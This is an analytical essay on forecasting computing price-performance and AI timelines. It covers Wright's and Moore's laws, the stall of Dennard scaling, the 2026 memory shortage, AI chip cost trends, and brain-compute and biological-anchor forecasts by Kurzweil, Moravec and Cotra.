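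Production of most technologies does level off eventually. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) found that the S-curves of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, had very similar shapes. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. These forecasts are of how much people use a technology, not what it costs, but they could supply the production figures used in Wright's law. Forecasts for technologies that are still growing are less precise. For solar power in 2050, the 90% range is 18 to 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, a 16-fold spread.

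If Wright's law is causal, chips kept improving because the market kept growing, which would suggest that shared incentives drove Moore's Law. If the time trend is right, chips would have improved at the same pace in a flat market, which would suggest that the opportunities were built into the technology. The hindcasts cannot show which explanation is right, because the market and the technology grew together for most of the period.

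### Being wrong by orders of magnitude

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. Other estimates are much higher or lower, but he argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by relatively few years.

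With a constant doubling time of T years, setting the target too low by a factor F makes the predicted date too early by T × log₂F years. A thousandfold error is about ten doublings, so the date is about ten years too early if the doubling time is one year. In Kurzweil's fitted formula, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the shift is slightly smaller. A target of 2 × 10^16 gives about 2024, and a target a thousand times higher gives 2032. His argument is therefore correct if the growth rate is right.

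But the effect of a given error depends on the growth rate. The table shows how many years it takes to gain a given factor, which is also the delay caused by underestimating the target by that factor.

| Gain, or error in the target | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 7 years | 9 years | 17 years |
| 1,000-fold | 10 years | 13 years | 25 years |
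| 1,000,000-fold | 20 years | 27 years | 50 years |

An error in the target shifts the predicted date by the same amount whether the target is near or far, but an error in the growth rate shifts it more for distant targets. If the forecaster assumes a doubling time of one year and the true doubling time is two and a half years, a hundredfold gain arrives 10 years late and a millionfold gain arrives 30 years late.

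Errors this large in the growth rate are realistic for computing. In Nordhaus's figures, price-performance doubled every 3.2 years in 1975–1985 and every 0.9 years in 1985–1995. Extending the first trend from 1985 gives a millionfold gain by about 2049, and extending the second from 1995 gives one by 2013. Even when the true growth rate never changes, 20 years of data are not enough to estimate it precisely. In the worked example, the estimated drift has a standard error of 0.2/√20, or 0.045, so the doubling time could easily be anywhere from 21 to 27 months, and a millionfold gain would take between 35 and 45 years.

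Kurzweil's own record gives his argument some support. His figures for 2023 fell about a hundredfold short of his forecast, which is a delay of roughly nine years at the 16-month doubling time he now uses. Whether that is a small error depends on what someone planned to use the date for.

### What the error formula leaves out

The random walk has no lower bound, so a forecast based on it can go past a physical limit. Farmer and Lafond give the example of coal plants, which typically have an efficiency of about a third. Even a spectacular improvement to two thirds of the theoretical limit would only halve the coal they need. A forecaster who looked only at past costs would miss this constraint, which engineers know from physics.

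Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, argues that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He estimates that only about a tenfold gain remains by the time such a curve begins to depart from the exponential. His estimate fits the logistic, the standard S-curve. The percentage by which a logistic falls below the matching exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential and can still grow tenfold.

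A shortfall of 10% is also very hard to detect because, with a K of 0.2, it is half the size of a typical year's shock. If performance has been doubling every two years, a tenfold gain takes less than seven years at the old rate, so the data give little warning before growth slows sharply. This is a strong objection to extrapolating any single method of making chips, but a weaker one to Kurzweil's larger claim, which relies on a succession of methods.

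The cause of a trend can also change. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any formula for a technology's cost is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially. The cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well, but then Ford brought out better cars that cost more.

Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks separately. They reply that their data contain several, so the measured errors already include the effect, and that forecasting still worked. That is a fair answer when the forecaster knows only a technology's past costs, but it is less helpful to someone with specific reasons to expect a break. In 1975 Moore halved his forecast growth rate because he saw that one source of growth was nearly exhausted. He could not have derived that change from the past trend.

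The formula also does not account for how the forecaster chose the technology. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. They made this choice using each technology's full record, which nobody forecasting at the time would have had. Their results therefore describe technologies that did improve, and understate the risk of relying on one that might not.

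If 50 technologies had no true trend, and each had a K of 0.2 and 20 years of data, the best of them would appear to improve by about 10% a year by luck alone. That is as fast as solar panels improved in Farmer and Lafond's data. But selection cannot explain a trend as steep as Moore's Law, because the worked example's fall of 0.35 a year is nearly eight standard errors from zero.

Choosing a technology for its smooth record can, however, make a real trend look more reliable than it is. If 50 technologies all have a true K of 0.2, the one with the smoothest record will have a measured K of about 0.13. A forecaster using that value would expect a ten-year forecast to be off by a factor of 1.7, when the right figure is 2.2.

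## Where the hardware trend bent or broke

In the 1990s, a forecaster could extrapolate almost any measure of computing hardware and reach much the same conclusion, because each process generation made transistors smaller, cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient. These measures have diverged since about 2004. Clock speed has barely risen in two decades. Transistors still shrink, but they no longer get much cheaper. The price of memory roughly tripled during 2026, but computation per dollar on AI chips has been doubling every 1.7 years.

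### The end of free speed

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, when chipmakers could not lower the voltage much further because leakage would have wasted more power than the lower voltage saved.

At a fixed voltage, power per unit of area doubles with each generation if the clock rate keeps rising. Even at a constant clock rate, it rises 1.4-fold, because the same area holds twice as many transistors, each with 0.71 times the capacitance.

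Chipmakers therefore stopped raising the clock rate. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, dates the stall to 2003–04. Intel's fastest processors stayed at or below 4 gigahertz for more than a decade, and the best desktop processors of the mid-2020s reach only about 6. If clock rates had kept rising by 40% every two years, they would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2024.

As a result, new processors sped up ordinary software by much less than before. On standard tests of tasks such as compiling code and compressing video, the speed of Intel's desktop processors rose by about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% a year until 2004, and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. The doubling time went from a year and a half to more than four years.

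Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps only if the software can divide its work among them. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

1 / [(1 − p) + p/n].

If 95% of a program's work can be split across cores (p = 0.95), 16 cores make the program about 9 times as fast and 64 cores make it about 15 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% still runs one step at a time.

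Heat also limits how many cores can work at once. If power per unit of area rises 1.4-fold with each generation, then after two generations only about half the chip can run at full speed within the old power limit. Engineers call the idle part "dark silicon". Flamm cites a projection that dark silicon could reach 50% of a chip by 2018.

Graphics processors (GPUs) were less affected. They contain thousands of simple cores, originally meant for drawing images. Neural networks suit them because most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to split among many cores. Buyers with this kind of work kept getting rapid improvements after other buyers had stopped getting them.

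Energy per operation has kept falling, but more slowly than under Dennard scaling, which cut the energy of each switch by 64% every generation, or by half every 1.4 years if a generation lasts two years. Dividing rated power by peak speed gives about 1.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation for Nvidia's A100 of 2020, 0.7 for its H100, and 0.56 for its GB300 of 2025. At that rate, energy per 16-bit operation halves roughly every four years. The GB300 uses only about 0.09 picojoules for a 4-bit operation, which means that much of the recent saving comes from using less precise numbers.

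### Denser transistors that are not much cheaper

Component counts have held up better than clock speed. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors and the GB300, nine years later, has 208 billion, doubling about every 2.4 years. But the GB300 consists of two very large chips that work as one. Transistors per square millimetre rose only about fivefold over the same period, doubling every 3.8 years.

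Moore's original argument was about cost, where the slowdown is greater. Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, a talk that preceded the paper of the same name, worked out that if each generation cuts transistor cost by a fraction f and a new generation arrives every N years, the yearly fall in cost is 1 − (1 − f)^(1/N).

| Cut in transistor cost per generation | Every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 4 years |
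|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% a year | 21% a year | 16% a year |
| 30% | 16% a year | 11% a year | 9% a year |
| 20% | 11% a year | 7% a year | 5% a year |

The top left figure describes the industry after the speed-up of the 1990s. At that rate, a transistor becomes 32 times cheaper in ten years. At the bottom right rate, its price falls by less than half over the same period. Flamm wrote "We may be here!" beside the bottom row.

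New chip generations were arriving more slowly, and each saved less money. Intel's two-year cycle ended with its 14-nanometre generation in 2014, and by 2018 the company was taking about four years to reach the next one. Savings shrank because processing a given area of silicon was becoming more expensive. Chipmakers had previously offset this by moving to larger wafers, but they last did so around 2002, and the next size, 450 millimetres, was never adopted. According to figures Intel published in 2015, its processing cost per unit of area rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014.

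Memory also stopped getting cheaper as quickly. Flamm calculated from Micron's investor presentations that the cost of producing a bit of DRAM fell by about 30% a year before 2012 but only 10 to 15% a year in 2015–17. South Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2% a year until 2016. Nvidia and AMD, which pay other companies to make their chips, skipped the 20-nanometre generation and kept their graphics processors on the 28-nanometre one for five years.

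### The dispute over Intel

Intel denied that its costs were falling more slowly. Its 2012 chart for investors showed the annual fall in transistor cost slowing from about 30% to 18% after 2007. Its 2015 chart covered many of the same years but showed annual falls of only 12 to 18% up to 2012, rising to 19% by 2014. The lower figures for earlier years made the recent trend look better. Flamm suggests that Intel had probably stopped counting the transistors on real chips and switched to a theoretical density, which leaves out the space that complex wiring takes up.

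Intel may still have done better than its competitors because it made so many copies of each design. A set of masks for a 14-nanometre chip cost an estimated $10 million to $18 million. Processing each wafer cost roughly $6,000 to $10,000, and the masks added $2,000 to $3,600 to that if a company made 5,000 wafers, but less than $200 if it made 100,000.

The economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel made a different case against a slowdown. Flamm's index of Intel's list prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 73% a year around 2000 but by less than 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. Byrne and colleagues argued that list prices became misleading after 2006, because Intel left them unchanged and gave large customers private discounts on older chips. Using only the prices of newly released chips, they found that prices had kept falling by about 40% a year.

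Flamm tested this with 1,580 monthly prices from internet retailers, covering 163 processor models from 2000 to 2010. If Intel had begun to discount older chips heavily, their retail prices should have started to fall relative to list prices after 2006, but they did not. This is evidence against heavy discounting, though it can't rule out discounts that only large computer makers received.

Flamm's talk cites work by Sawyer and So showing that most of the disagreement comes from the choice of quality measure rather than the removal of older chips. Byrne and colleagues judged a processor by its score on a set of test programs, while Flamm used features such as clock speed, number of cores and memory on the chip. With those features included, the recent yearly price declines shrink to single-digit percentages.

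Flamm has the stronger case for a general slowdown, because the evidence from memory makers and contract manufacturers does not depend on Intel's price lists. Byrne and colleagues' data also stop in 2012, before the two-year cycle ended, so they provide little evidence about what followed.

Manufacturing since then fits Flamm's pessimistic row. TSMC started volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025, about three years after the 3-nanometre one. TSMC says a typical mix of circuits is about 15% denser. Press reports put the wafer price anywhere from 10% to 50% above the previous generation's. The cost per transistor would therefore have fallen by about 4% at best, and might have risen by 30%. The new transistors are still faster or more efficient.

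### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory prices rose steeply in 2026. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, attributes the shortage to demand from AI data centres exceeding the supply of DRAM. According to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which cites the research firm TrendForce, contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, with a further 20% rise likely in the fourth. Together, these increases would roughly triple prices in nine months (1.8 × 1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 3). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a lower TrendForce forecast of 10 to 15% for the fourth quarter, which would make the total increase about 2.8-fold.

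When prices were falling by 30% a year, they took about three years to fall to a third of their starting level. At the 10 to 15% a year in Micron's later cost figures, the same drop would take seven to ten years. The shortage therefore cancelled three to ten years of ordinary progress, depending on the trend used for comparison.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68% of* (2026) estimated that memory would make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. These companies could outbid makers of cheap electronics. Killian's *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (2026) reported that memory had come to make up as much as 64% of the cost of cheaper phones.

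Gangwar (2026) reports IDC's December forecast in the Android Authority article *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. IDC expected smartphones to cost 28.7% more on average in 2026 than a year earlier, with a further increase of 16.5% the year after. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the flash memory that stores files. IDC expected about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

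Demand started the price rise, but suppliers' decisions have prolonged it. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said the leading manufacturers would cut DRAM supply by 30 to 50% over the following two to three quarters. In the 1980s a firm that held back supply would have lost customers to its many rivals, but by 2011 three firms already had 80 to 90% of DRAM sales.

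Forecasters have repeatedly pushed back their estimates of when the shortage will end. In February 2026 IDC expected prices to stabilise by mid-2027, according to a Reuters story in the Denver Gazette. By December it expected relief only in the second half of 2028. Kwon (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, reports that SK hynix had in effect sold its DRAM output through 2029, counting contracts still under negotiation, and that Samsung expected shortages until 2028. Both companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts.

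The shortage is still probably temporary. Prices have risen far above production costs, which gives manufacturers a reason to build more capacity. For flash memory, Kwon reports that TrendForce expected supply to grow by 25 to 30% in 2027 and contract prices to start falling in the first quarter. For DRAM, EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecast price rises of no more than 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027. There is also a precedent in the 1990s, when a steep fall in DRAM prices made up for several slow years.

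Even if the trend resumed, it would be the slower trend of the years after 2012. Some effects could also outlast the shortage. Popal (2026), an analyst at IDC, expects memory supply to stabilise in 2028 but says the era of cheap smartphones "is over", because some of the small brands that made them will not survive.

### Kurzweil's formula against real chips

By Kurzweil's fitted formula, $1,000 should buy 10^17.0 calculations per second in 2026. The fairest comparison is with AI chips, because he expected neural network calculations to dominate.

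How much computing $1,000 buys depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, accurate to about seven significant digits, so that old and new chips are comparable. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, which chips process faster. The H100 performs 67 trillion operations a second at 32 bits, about 990 trillion at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, puts the H100's 2023 price at $30,000, so $1,000 bought about 2.2 trillion (10^12.3) 32-bit operations a second.

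Kurzweil expected a hundredfold saving from neural-network calculations. We can allow for this either by multiplying the 32-bit figure by 100 or by using the speed at low precision, which measures the actual saving. Doing both would count the saving twice.

| Chip and year | Precision | Operations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Shortfall in powers of ten | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
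| H100, 2023 | 32-bit | 10^12.3 | 10^16.0 | 3.7 | 12 |
| H100, 2023 | 32-bit, times 100 | 10^14.3 | 10^16.0 | 1.7 | 5 |
| H100, 2023 | 16-bit | 10^13.5 | 10^16.0 | 2.5 | 8 |
| H100, 2023 | 8-bit | 10^13.8 | 10^16.0 | 2.2 | 7 |
| Google TPU v6e, 2024 | 8-bit | 10^14.7 | 10^16.4 | 1.7 | 5 |
| GB300, 2025 | 16-bit | 10^13.8 | 10^16.7 | 2.9 | 9 |
| GB300, 2025 | 4-bit | 10^14.5 | 10^16.7 | 2.2 | 7 |

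The last column compares each chip's year with the year the formula reaches the same price-performance. The figures for the TPU and the GB300 come from Epoch AI's estimates of performance per dollar, which measure performance as operations per second multiplied by bits of precision.

Every row falls short by a factor of 50 to 5,000. The allowance of 100 was too generous for the H100, which gains only a factor of 15 from 16-bit numbers and 30 from 8-bit ones. It isn't clear that Kurzweil should get the allowance at all, because his formula has no jump in 2000, when he says the figures switch to neural-network calculations, and it was already fitted to conventional machines before then.

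Other choices in the table mostly favour Kurzweil. The prices cover only the chip, while his earlier machines were whole computers, and the speeds are theoretical peaks. The TPU looks especially cheap because Google designs it for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not a market price. Two smaller corrections roughly cancel out. Kurzweil's $1,000, in 2000 dollars, is about $1,800 today, but chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and one neural connection needs both.

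The growth rate is a more serious problem for Kurzweil's formula than the level. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation, with a 90% range of 36 to 66%. *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives that figure. The formula requires 114 to 120% a year over the same period. Even the 16-month doubling time Kurzweil now uses implies 68% a year, slightly above the top of the range.

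Three years is a short record, and progress within it was uneven. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But growth also averaged 49% a year over the nine years from the P100 of 2016 to the GB300, which is about 37 times as cost-effective.

If the average had grown by another 49% in 2026, $1,000 would buy about 10^14.4 8-bit operations a second by the end of the year, which is 2.6 powers of ten below the formula's figure. At these rates the shortfall grows tenfold about every six years. Epoch AI's series stops before the worst of the memory shortage, which probably made growth slower in 2026. AI chips use stacks of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce expected the newest type to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in a GB300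 would cost between $6,900 and $12,700.

### Did a sixth paradigm arrive?

Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 because transistor parts would be too few atoms wide to shrink further. His date was reasonable, since the regular two-year cycle ended in 2014, although component counts kept rising. But he was wrong about the cause, because heat and cost slowed the industry well before it reached that limit. In 2019 the narrowest parts of a leading transistor were still about 25 atoms wide, and the closest wires were about 40 nanometres apart.

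The three-dimensional circuits Kurzweil expected as the sixth paradigm did arrive in flash memory. Flamm reports that Micron stopped shrinking its flash cells at 16 nanometres and began stacking them instead. Manufacturers deposit many layers and then etch holes through all of them at once, so each extra layer adds storage without needing its own finely printed pattern. This lowers the cost per bit, as shrinking used to.

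Stacking finished chips, as in high-bandwidth memory, works differently, because twelve stacked chips cost at least twelve times as much as one. If each of the 11 joins works 99% of the time, about 10% of the stacks are faulty. Customers buy stacked memory anyway because its short vertical connections move data faster and with less energy. Stacking processors is harder, since two layers produce twice the heat under the same surface. The calculating circuits in AI chips are therefore still mostly built in a single layer.

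Most of the progress in AI chips came from other sources. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 has about 200 times the performance of a P100, counting a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. This growth can be divided much as Moore divided the growth of 1959–1975.

| Source of growth, 2016–2025 | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More silicon in each processor | about 2.6 | 1.4 |
| More transistors per unit of area | about 5.2 | 2.4 |
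| Everything else | about 15 | 3.9 |
| Together | about 200 | 7.6 |

"Everything else" includes a somewhat faster clock, but most of it comes from specialised circuits. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to fetch and decode instructions. Since 2017 Nvidia's chips have included units that multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction, which spreads that overhead over many calculations. Low precision helps because a multiplier for shorter numbers needs far fewer transistors.

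Like the "cleverness" that Moore thought was running out in 1975, these gains have limits. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Once nearly all of a chip's area and energy goes into multiplication, further specialisation can't save much either. The gains also do little for work that needs precise numbers or doesn't divide into parallel pieces.

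Whether any of this is a new paradigm depends on how strictly one reads Kurzweil. In his earlier paradigm shifts, one kind of switch replaced another, from relays to tubes to transistors. Stacked chips, low-precision arithmetic and specialised processors all still use silicon transistors printed by lithography, so on a strict reading they extend the fifth paradigm. The nanotube circuits he thought promising in 2001 have not replaced silicon. He could answer that price-performance is what matters, and it has kept growing exponentially since the shrinking of transistors slowed. But he also expected each new paradigm to speed up that growth, and the computing a dollar buys now doubles every 1.7 years, compared with every year in the figure he reported in 2001.

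## From computing power to dates for AI

To turn a price-performance curve into a date for human-level AI, a forecaster has to estimate how much computation a human brain performs, find the year when that much becomes affordable, and assume that suitable software will follow. Kurzweil, Moravec and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra each used a version of this method.

### How much a brain computes

All three factors in Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain (10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16) are rough. Later counts found about 86 billion neurons, and neuroscientists often assume several thousand connections for each, so his figure for connections was probably too low. But an average neuron fires about once a second or less, not 200 times. With 7,000 connections per neuron and one signal a second, his method gives 6 × 10^14, about a thirtieth of his figure.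 Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compared several methods in a 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Most of the methods gave between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, and Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough.

Kurzweil's 2005 book halved the requirement to 10^16 but kept 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy it. Halving the target moves the date by less than a year, because his fitted formula reaches 10^16 in late 2022 and 2 × 10^16 in late 2023. The 10^16 figure covers only what each region of the brain does. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection in detail, and the formula reaches that figure in 2031.

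Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach his 2001 estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia reached a peak of 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2012. Human-level AI did not follow, and nobody at the time knew what program would produce it.

### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI, which he predicted for a later date, 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that by then a computer would pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges question people and a machine by text and try to tell them apart. In September 2026 he still held to a date around 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

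Kurzweil thought the best way to get the software for AI was to scan a brain and copy its design, preferably using robots the size of blood cells that would travel through its capillaries. He expected those robots by 2030, slightly too late for the AI he predicted for 2029. He also described a second route, in which developers would train large neural networks and have computers read all the world's literature. AI companies took something close to this second route, without using brain scans.

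As of December 2026, Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks much better than his reasoning for it. General-purpose models already do work that used to require specialists. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. AI companies still employ human researchers, so AI has not matched people at everything, but three years remain. If Kurzweil turns out to be right about 2029, it will be partly because spending has grown and algorithms have improved much faster than his argument required, making up for hardware that has fallen well behind his formula.

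### Moravec's forecasts and Allen's objection

Moravec's forecasts show the gap between hardware and software even more clearly. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10^13 operations per second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2030. Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed in 2003 for roughly $5 million. The hardware came early, but it did not produce humanlike ability, and *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous online list, counts the 2010 forecast as a failure.

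In 1998 Moravec raised the requirement tenfold. He reasoned that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the edge and motion detection of the human retina. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. If a low-precision operation counts as an instruction, which is a generous assumption, $1,000 worth of AI chip passed that level around 2024.

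Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the software step in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level software would require a scientific understanding of cognition, which does not grow exponentially. The more researchers learn about the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

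Kurzweil replied that software also improves exponentially. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster and algorithms about 43,000 times more efficient, for a combined gain of about 43 million times. On those figures, processor speed doubled every 18 months and algorithm efficiency every year. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be hopelessly complex, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes.

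The planning example is good evidence that algorithms can improve faster than chips, but mathematicians knew exactly what counted as a solution to that problem. Allen was concerned with abilities that nobody knew how to specify. He was right that neuroscience would move slowly, but wrong that AI had to wait for it. Developers avoided the complexity brake by training networks without understanding well how they worked inside.

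### Cotra's model and Yudkowsky's attack

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how much computation it would take to run a brain-sized program. Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, written while she was at Open Philanthropy, instead compared several ways of estimating the total computation needed to train one. One method counts the operations a human brain performs while it learns during childhood and youth. At 10^15 operations per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, the total is 10^24. Another adds up the computation in all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history leading to humans, which comes to about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these two, for training a brain-sized neural network with the methods of 2020.

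Cotra then projected when someone could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. She assumed roughly that price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each double every two and a half years and that spending doubles every two years. At those rates, the computation available doubles 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 times a year. Going from 10^24 to 10^41 takes 56 doublings, or 43 years, even assuming spending could keep growing for that long. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. After weighting the estimates, Cotra put even odds on it arriving by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved the date to about 2040.

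Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use different algorithms, so knowing how much computation one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs, and that nobody can estimate the computation required by an algorithm that hasn't been invented. He pointed to Moravec's predicted date of 2010 as an earlier failure of the same method. He also noted that forecasters have tended to predict human-level AI about thirty years from the time of writing, as Cotra's report did.

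Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, answered that the framework was more useful as a loose upper limit than as a precise forecast. If existing methods would work at some enormous scale, a better algorithm can only make the date earlier. This is a fair defence of using the model as a limit, but it does not justify the median of 2050, which readers were always likely to remember.

### Price-performance, spending and algorithms

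The computing power available for AI grows when computation gets cheaper and when companies spend more on chips. Better algorithms and data also get more out of each calculation. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year over a similar period, so spending must have grown about 1.7-fold a year (2.5/1.49).

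Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become six times as efficient each year, so a developer could reach the same performance a year later with a sixth of the computation. The method, which Epoch AI describes, combines leading models' scores with estimates of the computation used to train them, then separates the improvement due to extra computation from the rest.

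| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of chips | 1.5-fold | 0.6 |
| Spending on chips | 1.7-fold | 0.7 |
| Algorithms and data | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Together | 15-fold | 3.9 |

Price-performance supplies only about 15% of the doublings. Over three years it gives a 3.3-fold gain, while all three sources together give about 3,400-fold.

The two kinds of progress have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when price-performance was growing by only about 6% a year. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four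 measures of capability, driven by reasoning models.

A sharper break came in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each one predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that since February the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025. Nobody could have predicted this acceleration from chip prices, though the evidence for it comes from a few models from one company, tested on that company's own code.

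The sixfold estimate is the least certain number in the table. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At sixfold a year, it would have risen 47,000-fold. Even at the lower rate, price-performance accounts for only about a quarter of the total doublings.

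Scale explains some of the gap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% in a small training run but makes one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Patel and Han's small runs would mostly not show such a gain. The gain also can't be credited to algorithms or computation alone, because the method is worth little without the large run. Conversely, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that programmers work hard to keep ever larger groups of chips busy, and that the result is counted as growth in computation rather than in algorithms.

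Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, although computation remains perhaps the most important resource for research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10^26, more than nine times that limit.

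These figures help show where Cotra's forecast went wrong. Astra's training run was about 900 times the 10^24 operations of a human upbringing, but far below most of Cotra's other estimates. But those estimates assumed 2020 methods. If efficiency has since grown sixfold a year, Astra's run was equivalent to about 4 × 10^31 operations by 2020 standards, in the lower part of her range for brain-sized networks. In that case, the requirement may have been reasonable and the assumed pace of algorithmic progress much too slow. At Patel and Han's rate, the run was equivalent to only about 4 × 10^28 operations, and the requirement looks too high.

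Even for hardware alone, operations per second measure only part of the progress. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Are rival laboratories converging?

Companies that compete and keep secrets have produced AI of very similar ability. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for the best models from six developers up to December 2025.

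| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 152–158 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152 | 149–157 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 147–153 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 145–150 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 145 | 140–152 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145 | 142–147 |

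All six were within nine points of one another, while the best score had risen 28 points since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The leaders were still close a year later, when Bogaart and colleagues scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169.

This is weak evidence of technological convergence, because the laboratories share so much. Nearly all of them build on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and researchers still move between the companies. The American laboratories run their models on chips from a few designers, and TSMC makes most of those chips. The laboratories also aim at many of the same tests, and the index is built from such tests.

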